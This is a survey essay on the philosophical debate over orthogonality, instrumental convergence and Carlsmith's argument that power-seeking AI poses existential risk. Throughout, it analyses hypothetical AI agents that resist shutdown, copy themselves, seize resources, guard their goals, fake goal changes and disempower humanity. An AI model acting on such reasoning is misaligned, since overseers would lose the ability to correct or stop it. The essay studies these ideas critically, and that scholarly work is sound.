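# The philosophical debate over orthogonality, instrumental convergence and goal-directed AI

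## The three theses and the argument built from them

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an artificial agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, however strange or trivial. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same things as means to those goals, such as their own survival and control over resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out both theses in 2012, drawing on earlier work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. They are usually accompanied by a third claim, that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they will act to bring about certain outcomes. These three claims are the core of a well-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about each claim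 and about how strong a version of it the argument requires.

### Goals, utilities and rewards

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. If someone saves money to visit her sister, saving is an instrumental goal, and the visit is at least closer to a final one. Survival can be either. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, while a software agent might value staying in operation only for what that allows it to do.

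Much of the literature describes an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. An expected utility maximiser multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a chess program assigns 10 to a win, 4 to a draw and 0 to a loss. A safe line of play that always draws has an expected utility of 4. A risky line that wins half the time and loses the other half has an expected utility of 5, so the program takes the risk. If a draw were worth 6, it would play safe. Calling an agent an expected utility maximiser describes only how it chooses, given what it values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) points out that the agent could rank outcomes in any way.

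Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical score for the states it reaches or the actions it takes, and adjusting its behaviour to score higher. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. It is part of the training process and is distinct from the system's utility function, though the two are easily confused. The system can end up pursuing something other than what the reward function scores highly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent that learned, in training, to open chests with keys. It came to pursue the keys as well as the chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

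### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's theses

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The paper, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, opens with the example of a chess-playing robot (Omohundro, 2008). He writes that without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for other people's safety.

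This follows even if nobody builds hostility into the robot. A robot that has been switched off can't play chess, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that allows the shutdown. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, including chess. If someone changed the robot's utility function, all its later behaviour would serve a different goal, so it has reason to protect the function it has. Omohundro (2009) illustrates this last point in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the paper, with the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books.

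Omohundro also argued for treating advanced systems as expected utility maximisers. Take an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by its own standards, and other agents can exploit it. A theorem from economics shows more generally that an agent is open to such losses if it does not behave as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro therefore thought that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove these flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. Tarsney is sceptical of this kind of argument. Bostrom accepts most of Omohundro's picture, but observes that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never expects to meet anyone who would exploit them.

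Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated two questions that the chess robot example combines: which goals an intelligent system could have, and what having a goal would lead it to do. His answer to the first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are axes "along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning, and working out means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and even that claim has stronger and weaker readings.

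Bostrom answers the question of behaviour with the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five kinds: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's cognition, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

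He combines the two theses in his example of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The orthogonality thesis allows such a system to be extremely intelligent. It could calculate more decimals with more computers, which can be built from almost any matter and run on almost any energy. Humans would matter to the system because they might switch it off or change its goal, and because they too consist of usable matter. It might work peacefully with people for as long as cooperation produced more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

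A modest-sounding goal may not remove the problem. An expected utility maximiser that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check its count, because each check slightly raises the probability of success. This assumes that the agent is a maximiser and that no other available action has higher expected utility. Bostrom also qualifies the general claim that agents would seek more resources. An agent that cannot expand easily, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may lose more than it gains by trying to acquire them.

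### The argument from power-seeking

The most detailed version of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. He asks how likely it is that six claims will all come true by 2070. Thorstad has since given the premises short names:

| Premise | Content | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. | Forecasts of AI progress |
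| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | The usefulness of goal-directed systems |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and evidence about training |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, doing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | Instrumental convergence |
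| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | A strong form of convergence, with claims about AI capabilities and human responses |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | Views about what makes the future valuable |

The systems at issue have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, which for Carlsmith means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And their models are good enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans in this sense, but its model covers only the game.

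Carlsmith does not require such a system to be an expected utility maximiser, or to have simple, long-term or constant goals, so his argument does not depend on Omohundro's economics. But predicting that a system will seek power still requires assuming that it plans consistently enough to notice when power would help and to act accordingly. If "planning" means something looser, the prediction may fail, and Carlsmith says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

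He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true. He gave Possibility about 65%, and the whole chain came to roughly 5%, a figure he called highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. He offers his own subjective probabilities mainly so that other people can see which premise they reject.

Instrumental convergence is used mainly in the middle of the argument, to link misaligned behaviour to power-seeking. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a mistake about the facts. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it doesn't threaten anyone's control over the future unless the system also tries, say, to hack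 into more computing power or to prevent engineers from removing it. Carlsmith's version of the convergence claim is that if a capable, strategically aware system sometimes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, then by default we should expect it to also seek, in some circumstances, power that its designers did not intend it to have.

Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might give systems habits of thought that steer them away from plans for gaining power, even if other faults remain. Such a system would have to repeatedly pass over a route to its objectives that it was well placed to notice. Carlsmith thinks this would be delicate to achieve, but he does not rule it out.

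Convergence also supports Alignment Difficulty, because if power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that power would not help a system achieve. Orthogonality supports the same premise, and its role is clearest in Tarsney's reconstruction. If orthogonality is true, no level of intelligence guarantees that a system will care about human welfare or about what is morally right, so any good goals it has must come from somewhere else.

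Goal-directedness enters near the start of the argument. Carlsmith expects planning systems mainly because they would be useful, since tasks like running an experiment or selling a product involve choosing actions for their results. He adds that planning might also emerge in systems whose developers never intended it. But he is wary of inferring too much from human examples, because past claims that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task have often been wrong.

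### What each thesis leaves open

Orthogonality alone is not enough to predict how a superintelligence would behave, because if almost any goal is possible, so is almost any conduct, including devotion to human welfare. Bostrom therefore lists three ways people might still predict what such a system would do. They might know what goals its designers successfully gave it, they might know that it began as a copy of a human mind and kept some of that person's motives, or they might reason from instrumental goals that nearly any agent would share. The third way requires the least knowledge of the particular system, which is why the argument relies on it so heavily.

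Instrumental convergence applies only if a system has goals for the instrumental goals to serve. Thermostats and forest fires reliably bring about certain results, but they don't use a model of the world to choose anything, so Carlsmith does not count them as planners. Language models are a less clear case. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not mean that a model has adopted the plan. Tarsney regards language models on their own as not especially goal-directed, but he notes that developers can build them into language agents, systems in which a user states an objective in words and the model plans and acts towards it. Even then, the goal-directedness has to belong to the system as a whole, and the individual parts may lack it. Carlsmith describes a company that automates its chief executive's strategic planning with separate programs that propose plans, predict earnings, and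 judge what is legal and ethical. Together the programs pursue long-term earnings, although none of them does so alone.

Orthogonality and instrumental convergence together do not show that alignment is hard. They suggest that a system with bad goals would have reasons to seek power and that intelligence alone would not correct its goals, but they do not settle how often developers will produce such systems. Bostrom says in a footnote that orthogonality concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. Orthogonality does not imply that this would be difficult either. Bostrom also thought it was probably technically easier to build a system that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. He wrote this in 2012, before developers could state an objective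 to a language model in ordinary English, and Thorstad argues that one can no longer simply assume that people will have to hard-code crude goals into advanced systems. Tarsney, who defends a form of convergence, leaves open whether alignment will prove hard.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument into separate claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Researchers can test for this without taking a view on final goals, but a positive result would not settle either Power-Seeking or Disempowerment.

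### Three strengths of the convergence claim

In stating the convergence thesis, Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful, marking the inference with the word "implying". Thorstad states the premise and the conclusion as separate claims and adds a stronger one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe.

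Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds for it. Most people also pursue money to some extent. But Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to gain control over all of humanity. An agent with several goals may reject a means that serves one of them because it would harm the others. This is one of several objections to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful.

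The distinction matters because writers often defend one claim and then use another. Thorstad finds that several recent authors, including Leonard Dung and Adam Bales and two colleagues, define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone. One can assess that claim by thinking about goals and means, without examining any actual agent. Goal Pursuit is a prediction about behaviour, so it depends on what else agents value and how developers have trained them. An AI system copying itself to another server to avoid a shutdown would be an instance of pursuit, but it would provide little evidence about whether many systems would go as far as disempowering humanity.

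Thorstad holds that the argument from power-seeking needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to reach Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Carlsmith's wording suggests that a somewhat weaker claim could be enough. His fourth premise mentions only "some" deployed systems, and his fifth concerns the combined effect of their power-seeking, so a minority of systems might suffice if they were capable enough. But without a general tendency, it is unclear why we should expect even that minority to appear. A defender who gives up the claim about a wide range of agents therefore needs evidence about the particular systems that developers are likely to build.

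### Where the disagreement lies

Omohundro (2016) considers the case for self-protection nearly settled. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he reduces it to a single conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play once you are turned off, then you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this and explains it to his friends. Omohundro is puzzled that very intelligent people resist it so fiercely. But the conditional shows only that a chess player has a reason to avoid shutdown. It does not show how that reason weighs against any other goals the player has, or whether anyone will build a system whose only goal is chess.

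Some critics reject the idea of basic AI drives altogether. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, attributes to Omohundro the view that for goal-seeking systems the goals will "always justify the means". This overstates his claim, since he described tendencies that designers could counteract. Thorstad's criticism is more limited. He argues that the leading defences of convergence fail to establish the catastrophic version, and that the weaker versions, if they are all anyone has shown, cannot support the argument from power-seeking. He does not try to prove that AI agents will leave humanity in control.

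Tarsney takes a position between these. He thinks the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal contains an important truth, but that neither the informal presentations nor the existing theorems have stated it in a form that is both precise and general. Even his own, more exact version may be of limited use for prediction. Without knowing something about an agent's final goals, one often cannot tell which option would give it more power, and in those cases convergence does not help predict its choice. He expects the prediction to be more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

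## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

Readers have taken Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to mean at least three things. On the possibility reading, highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. On the no-extra-difficulty reading, designing such an agent need be no harder than working out how to achieve its goal, however strange that goal is. On the independence reading, we can infer nothing from an agent's intelligence about which goals it is likely to have. Only the independence reading is about what to expect from AI systems, and arguments about what could exist do not support it.

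A skilled pharmacist could fill a capsule with almost any powder, including cyanide. But well-made capsules nearly always hold medicine, because the people with the skill and equipment to make them are trying to make medicine and can test the result. The range of possible fillings therefore doesn't show that a capsule from a pharmacy is as likely to contain cyanide as aspirin, or that a capsule's quality is no evidence of its contents. If pharmacists couldn't test the result, we would have reason to worry, but that reason would come from how pharmacies work and very little from the range of powders that fit into a capsule.

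Critics accuse defenders of the thesis of shifting from the possibility reading to the independence reading. When someone assumes that a superintelligent machine would be kind, defenders argue only that an unkind one could exist. They then use the same thesis as a reason to expect unkind machines, arguing that because there are vastly many possible goals and few are compatible with human survival, an AI's goals will almost certainly be incompatible with it. This argument treats AI development as something like a random draw from all possible goals, which the possibility reading does not support. Justifying any particular probability distribution over goals is a separate problem, which also arises in the mathematical work on power-seeking. The name of the thesis adds to the confusion between the two readings, because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated".

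The charge fits some of the defenders' wording better than it fits their arguments. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, the longest defence of the thesis, at one point restates it as the claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". A reader could easily take this to mean that intelligence is no guide to an agent's likely goals, although "could" keeps it a claim about possibilities. But Armstrong also says that a specific team will build the first advanced AIs with specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow target in the space of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee good goals.

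### Armstrong's case for possibility

An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* says its informal purpose is to oppose the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and everything would be fine. The draft is aimed at philosophers more than programmers, and it will have succeeded if people with that instinct have to give positive arguments for it.

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a desire to be stupid. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, since a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, would cripple any agent that had it. He drops any claim about how goals and intelligence change over time, and defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any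 of the remaining goals.

Armstrong's main argument uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but suppose something with AIXI's resources had a goal G and had to design an agent of realistic size to achieve G in our world. It would choose the best of the physically possible designs, and that design could exist even though its designer could not. Someone who denies orthogonality for G has to say that no efficient real-world system with that goal is possible. They must then accept that a human society would fail to design one even with a million years, enormous resources and every incentive. They must also accept that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts, since the society would itself be an efficient system pursuing G. Armstrong thinks this last consequence runs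 against everything we know about human nature.

The argument is strong on competence but weaker on final goals, which are the subject of the thesis. A society that pursued G because of bribes or threats would have G as an instrumental goal. Similarly, an ideal designer that wanted G would choose whichever agent achieved G best, which might be one that valued something else and produced G in pursuing it.

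Armstrong narrows this gap with an analogy. People with a gun to their heads will do almost anything, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. He proposes combining the gunman and the victim in a single AI, where a simple component checks for progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system if there is none. Whether G is the AI's final goal depends on whether one considers the intelligent part or the whole system. The intelligent part only wants to avoid punishment, but the whole system reliably brings about G from many starting points, which is Armstrong's informal test for having a goal. The difference hardly matters to anyone worried about what the system would do.

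He adds that human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers. If people can build human-level AI, they can presumably build it with goals that some human has had, and then push those goals further. They might build an agent whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, or combine two agents into one that pursues a compromise between their goals.

Armstrong distinguishes two ways orthogonality might fail for superintelligent AI. Incompleteness is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. Convergence is the claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, narrower than the range of present human motivations. Convergence is hard to believe, because designers who wanted a particular goal would do everything they could to stop the system from drifting away from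 it. Convergence requires them to fail for the vast majority of goals, even if they know about the danger. It also requires failed attempts to lead to the same few goals, when one might expect errors to scatter them more widely. Armstrong admits that his argument has less force against Incompleteness.

He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal, which would ask the oracle how to achieve that goal and then follow its answers. The combined system would act with superhuman skill. A critic could respond that an oracle clever enough to be useful would have goals of its own and might withhold its answers. But the critic would then have to explain why only systems with certain goals could be good at prediction.

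Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that humans could build, not to have proved it. The published version is more cautious on this point than the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, which states that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any final goal.

### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If he was right, no discovery could by itself change the conduct of an agent that had no relevant desire. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would arrive at certain beliefs and that those beliefs would give it good motives.

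Bostrom says that the thesis can draw support from Hume's view of motivation but does not depend on it. Even if beliefs sometimes motivate, the thesis would hold as long as an agent of any intelligence could have a standing desire strong enough to override the motives its beliefs produce. A woman may sincerely believe that she ought to give away her savings, feel some inclination to do so because of that belief, and still keep the money because she wants a house. An opponent of Hume who wants to reject the possibility reading therefore has to claim that moral beliefs would override every other motive in any sufficiently intelligent agent.

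Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses a weaker part of Hume's view, the distinction between questions of fact and questions of value. "How many paperclips will result from this action?" and "Which action would produce the most paperclips?" are both questions of fact. A system that answered them and then took the action it predicted would produce the most paperclips could plan very well without forming any view about what is good. It would not be making a mistake about the value of human life, because its calculations would not include that value. Someone could accept this and still believe that human life is objectively valuable, so the thesis doesn't imply moral relativism.

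### Whether strange goals carry a handicap

Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis is that pursuing a goal for its own sake involves no extra difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a lot of them. We would still remember to eat, and we would do scientific research if it led to better factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem, and the claim is that it could be at least as good at solving it as we would be, without needing to be twisted or blind in some way.

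Some goals are hopeless for any agent. One example is making the SHA512 value of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 turns any data into a scrambled string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to choose data that will give a particular string. We couldn't make progress on this goal even if someone paid us to, and neither could an agent that valued it for its own sake. This doesn't contradict the no-extra-difficulty reading, because all of the difficulty comes from the goal.

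The reading could still be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it could not notice how pointless they are, and perhaps this blind spot would harm the rest of its thinking. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would then outperform one that valued them. Arbital accepts that this would refute the claim, as would any special difficulty an agent had in keeping a strange goal as it modified itself.

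The number of possible minds does not show that a mind can want paperclips without being less capable as a result. If a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and some of them very likely want paperclips. But by the same reasoning some of them believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect those minds to be bad at engineering. Arbital therefore grants that this argument may support only a very weak form of orthogonality. A better argument is that a false belief about addition leads to other false beliefs, while a preference for paperclips need not interfere with predicting anything.

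Even people who take AI risk seriously disagree about how certain the orthogonality thesis is. In the comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to readers who are 99% confident in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano replies that 99% confidence would be far too high even if the required efficiency were only 50%, though he would then call the thesis very likely.

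His doubts don't support the view that intelligence will make AI good. If orthogonality fails, human values seem to him much more likely than paperclips to be ruled out as goals. For example, developers might be able to adequately supervise only goals that concern a system's own sensory data, in which case powerful AI systems could have only goals of that kind. The hopeful view that people can build an AI with good goals also assumes orthogonality, so it would not necessarily be good news if orthogonality were false.

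### Goals that change as intelligence grows

The arguments so far concern which agents could exist at a given moment. An agent might also begin with a strange goal and lose it as it becomes more intelligent. The usual reply is Omohundro's point that agents have reason to protect their goals. On this view, a paperclip maximiser will keep its goal because it expects fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them.

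In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Häggström (2019) calls the combination of orthogonality and instrumental convergence the only available framework for predicting what advanced AI would want, but says it is tentative and needs further scrutiny. He tests it against four difficulties: goals that contradict themselves by referring to the agent, a challenge from physics raised by Max Tegmark, moral realism, and the messiness of human motivation. The interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) also covers problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals, which matters when an agent has an instrumental reason to change its final goal.

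Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe many situations of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They distinguish a strong thesis, that almost any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in any environment, from a weak thesis, that almost any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong thesis. Arbital also uses the terms "strong" and "weak", but for a different distinction that doesn't involve environments.

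One of them is a game between an AI that values only paperclips and a person, Alice. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the AI gains 10 paperclips if Alice plays nice and none if she plays mean, and that it promises her a reward for playing nice that will use up 3 of them. Once she has played nice, the AI will have 7 paperclips if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, so it won't keep it. Alice foresees this and plays mean, and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose that the AI first rewrites its utility function, in a way that Alice can check, so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 5 paperclips. Breaking the promise is now worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the AI, and keeping it is worth 7. Alice can see that the AI will keep its promise, so she plays nice, and the AI ends up with 7 paperclips. Since 7 is better than nothing by its original standard, the AI had a reason to become an agent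 that also values keeping its word.

This works only if the AI expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. The result conflicts with the strong thesis because the change depends on intelligence. A less intelligent paperclip maximiser would not see the advantage and would keep valuing only paperclips. The weak thesis is unaffected, since an AI that is by far the most powerful agent doesn't need anyone's trust and can keep its original goal.

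This mechanism does not favour good values. An AI that has to split $100 with someone might make itself hate any deal that gives it less than $80, so that the other side gives way. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might make itself detest green paperclips, so that its enemies try to hurt it by making them and thereby serve its original goal. An AI would often do even better by pretending to have changed its goals, which gives others reason to be suspicious of any apparent change.

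Miller and colleagues also describe a route to something like Convergence. In their scenario, many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, even a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the AIs fail to agree on limits to the competition. Each would have to give more and more weight to being an attractive ally or a dangerous enemy, until the survivors had nearly the same utility function. Armstrong argues that agents would resist losing their goals, but in this scenario the agents that resist die. The conditions are demanding, however, and the shared goal would be whatever helps agents survive the competition, which could have little to do with morality.

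### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) accepts the orthogonality thesis but objects to how the argument for AI risk uses it. The paper reconstructs that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The first premise seems to be about general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The second seems to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

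Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout the argument. A generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do. Someone brought up to value only paperclips could later change her mind. So if intelligence means general intelligence, they see little reason to believe that it can go with any goal. If it means only instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the system would get out of control. Go programs already play better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. A Go program could become dangerous only if it could take into account facts outside the game, such as that it will not win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could do this would not also consider whether winning at Go is worth it.

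Müller and Cannon imagine an "AlphaGo+++". According to the risk argument, it could work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet the argument seems to assume that it could not conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first kind of reasoning but not the second. A defender could reply that no goal is better than any other, so the system could not discover a better one by reflecting, but they complain that people who warn of AI risk neither state nor defend this assumption.

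Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever humans can, but he leaves open how often it would. His main claim is that reflection would rarely change those goals. To decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, an agent needs some standard of what is better. An agent that still values only paperclips will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to.

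He allows for exceptions like those in his paper with Miller and Yampolskiy. A more powerful AI might offer the maximiser 10^17 paperclips to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also notes that a thought being "accessible" to AlphaGo+++ is ambiguous. It could mean that the system can consider whether a claim is true, or that it can also conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligence can consider any claim that humans can, but intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "worse" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the system would be right to reject the claim that killing everyone is worse, provided that doing so leaves the number of wins unchanged. If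 "worse" means "leaves less pleasure and more suffering in the world", the system could agree that killing everyone is worse and still have no reason to care.

Häggström has the stronger argument about validity. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that a general intelligence can do so. The risk argument would still hold if some highly capable systems did not. Carlsmith's version also requires a system to surpass humans only at some tasks that confer power, not in every domain. Such a system could plan and seek power without losing its original goal.

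Häggström's positive case is less secure. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and he concludes that it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental. But an ability that serves an agent's goals can also change them, as sometimes happens when people read philosophy. When he argues that the paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, he assumes that it has one clear goal and judges everything by it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an AI could not rise above its narrow view, and Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

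Humans do not obviously have such goals, and Häggström says it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since people on hunger strike still feel hungry but don't let hunger decide what they do. He also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. That is possible, but one could only establish it by studying AI systems, including how training changes their values.

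### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, a superintelligence might discover these truths as it would discover mathematical truths, and then act on them. Häggström points out that this assumes that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them makes such an agent act accordingly. He calls the combination of these three assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply to Müller and Cannon.

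Many specialists accept parts of it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of those working on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily bring some motivation or reason to act, and about 45% favoured externalism, which denies this. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would accept both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

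Moral truths may be harder to discover than mathematical ones. Errors in arithmetic lead to contradictions or to practical failures such as collapsed bridges, but a person with mistaken moral views may be consistent and predict events as well as anyone. A moral realist who compares ethics with mathematics therefore has to explain how intelligence would correct moral mistakes.

If a superintelligence had moral knowledge, it might give the best available answer to any moral question and write excellent ethics papers. Dung observes that the orthogonality thesis allows for this, because the thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and moral knowledge is neither a goal nor a motive. If a system's only final goal is to make paperclips, learning that paperclips are not worth the harm gives it no reason, by the standard of that goal, to stop making them.

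Dung argues that internalism does not close this gap between knowledge and motive. An amoralist professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice without caring about doing what is right. A strong internalist would deny that she really judges anything to be wrong, because a real moral judgement would move her. But the internalist can accept that such a professor could exist and be extremely intelligent. In the same way, if an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can say only that it never made a sincere moral judgement, which doesn't make the AI any less dangerous.

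Defenders of the argument from moral realism therefore have to say whether making a moral judgement includes being motivated to act on it. If it does, intelligence may not be enough to make an agent capable of moral judgement. If it doesn't, an agent may judge correctly and do nothing about it. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can defeat the moral one. A superintelligence might not be normal or rational in these senses, or might have stronger motives.

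A moral realist may respond that knowingly doing wrong is irrational, and that a superintelligence would surely be rational. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. One can agree with Parfit that this is irrational without thinking that the man is unintelligent. He might be very good at planning, including scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means this kind of skill, so a moral realist can accept the thesis and still say that some goals are contrary to reason.

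The more promising objection is empirical. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations depend on each other as they develop. His evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers might not be able to remove a system's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general problem-solving. Railton doesn't claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, so his suggestion is compatible with the possibility reading. But it counts against the independence reading, because it implies that very intelligent systems would tend to acquire moral abilities by default.

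Dung replies that having moral abilities is not the same as having moral motives. This is a good reply if Railton means only that intelligent systems would recognise ethical considerations. It is weaker if responding to those considerations includes being moved by them, which is a natural way to read his words. But the evidence from psychopaths is limited because humans share an evolutionary history, and abilities that occur together in us may not occur together in a machine.

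Even an AI that did what was objectively right might not be safe for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient way to use that matter. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to us and convert nearly everything else.

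### What a defender and a critic would still have to show

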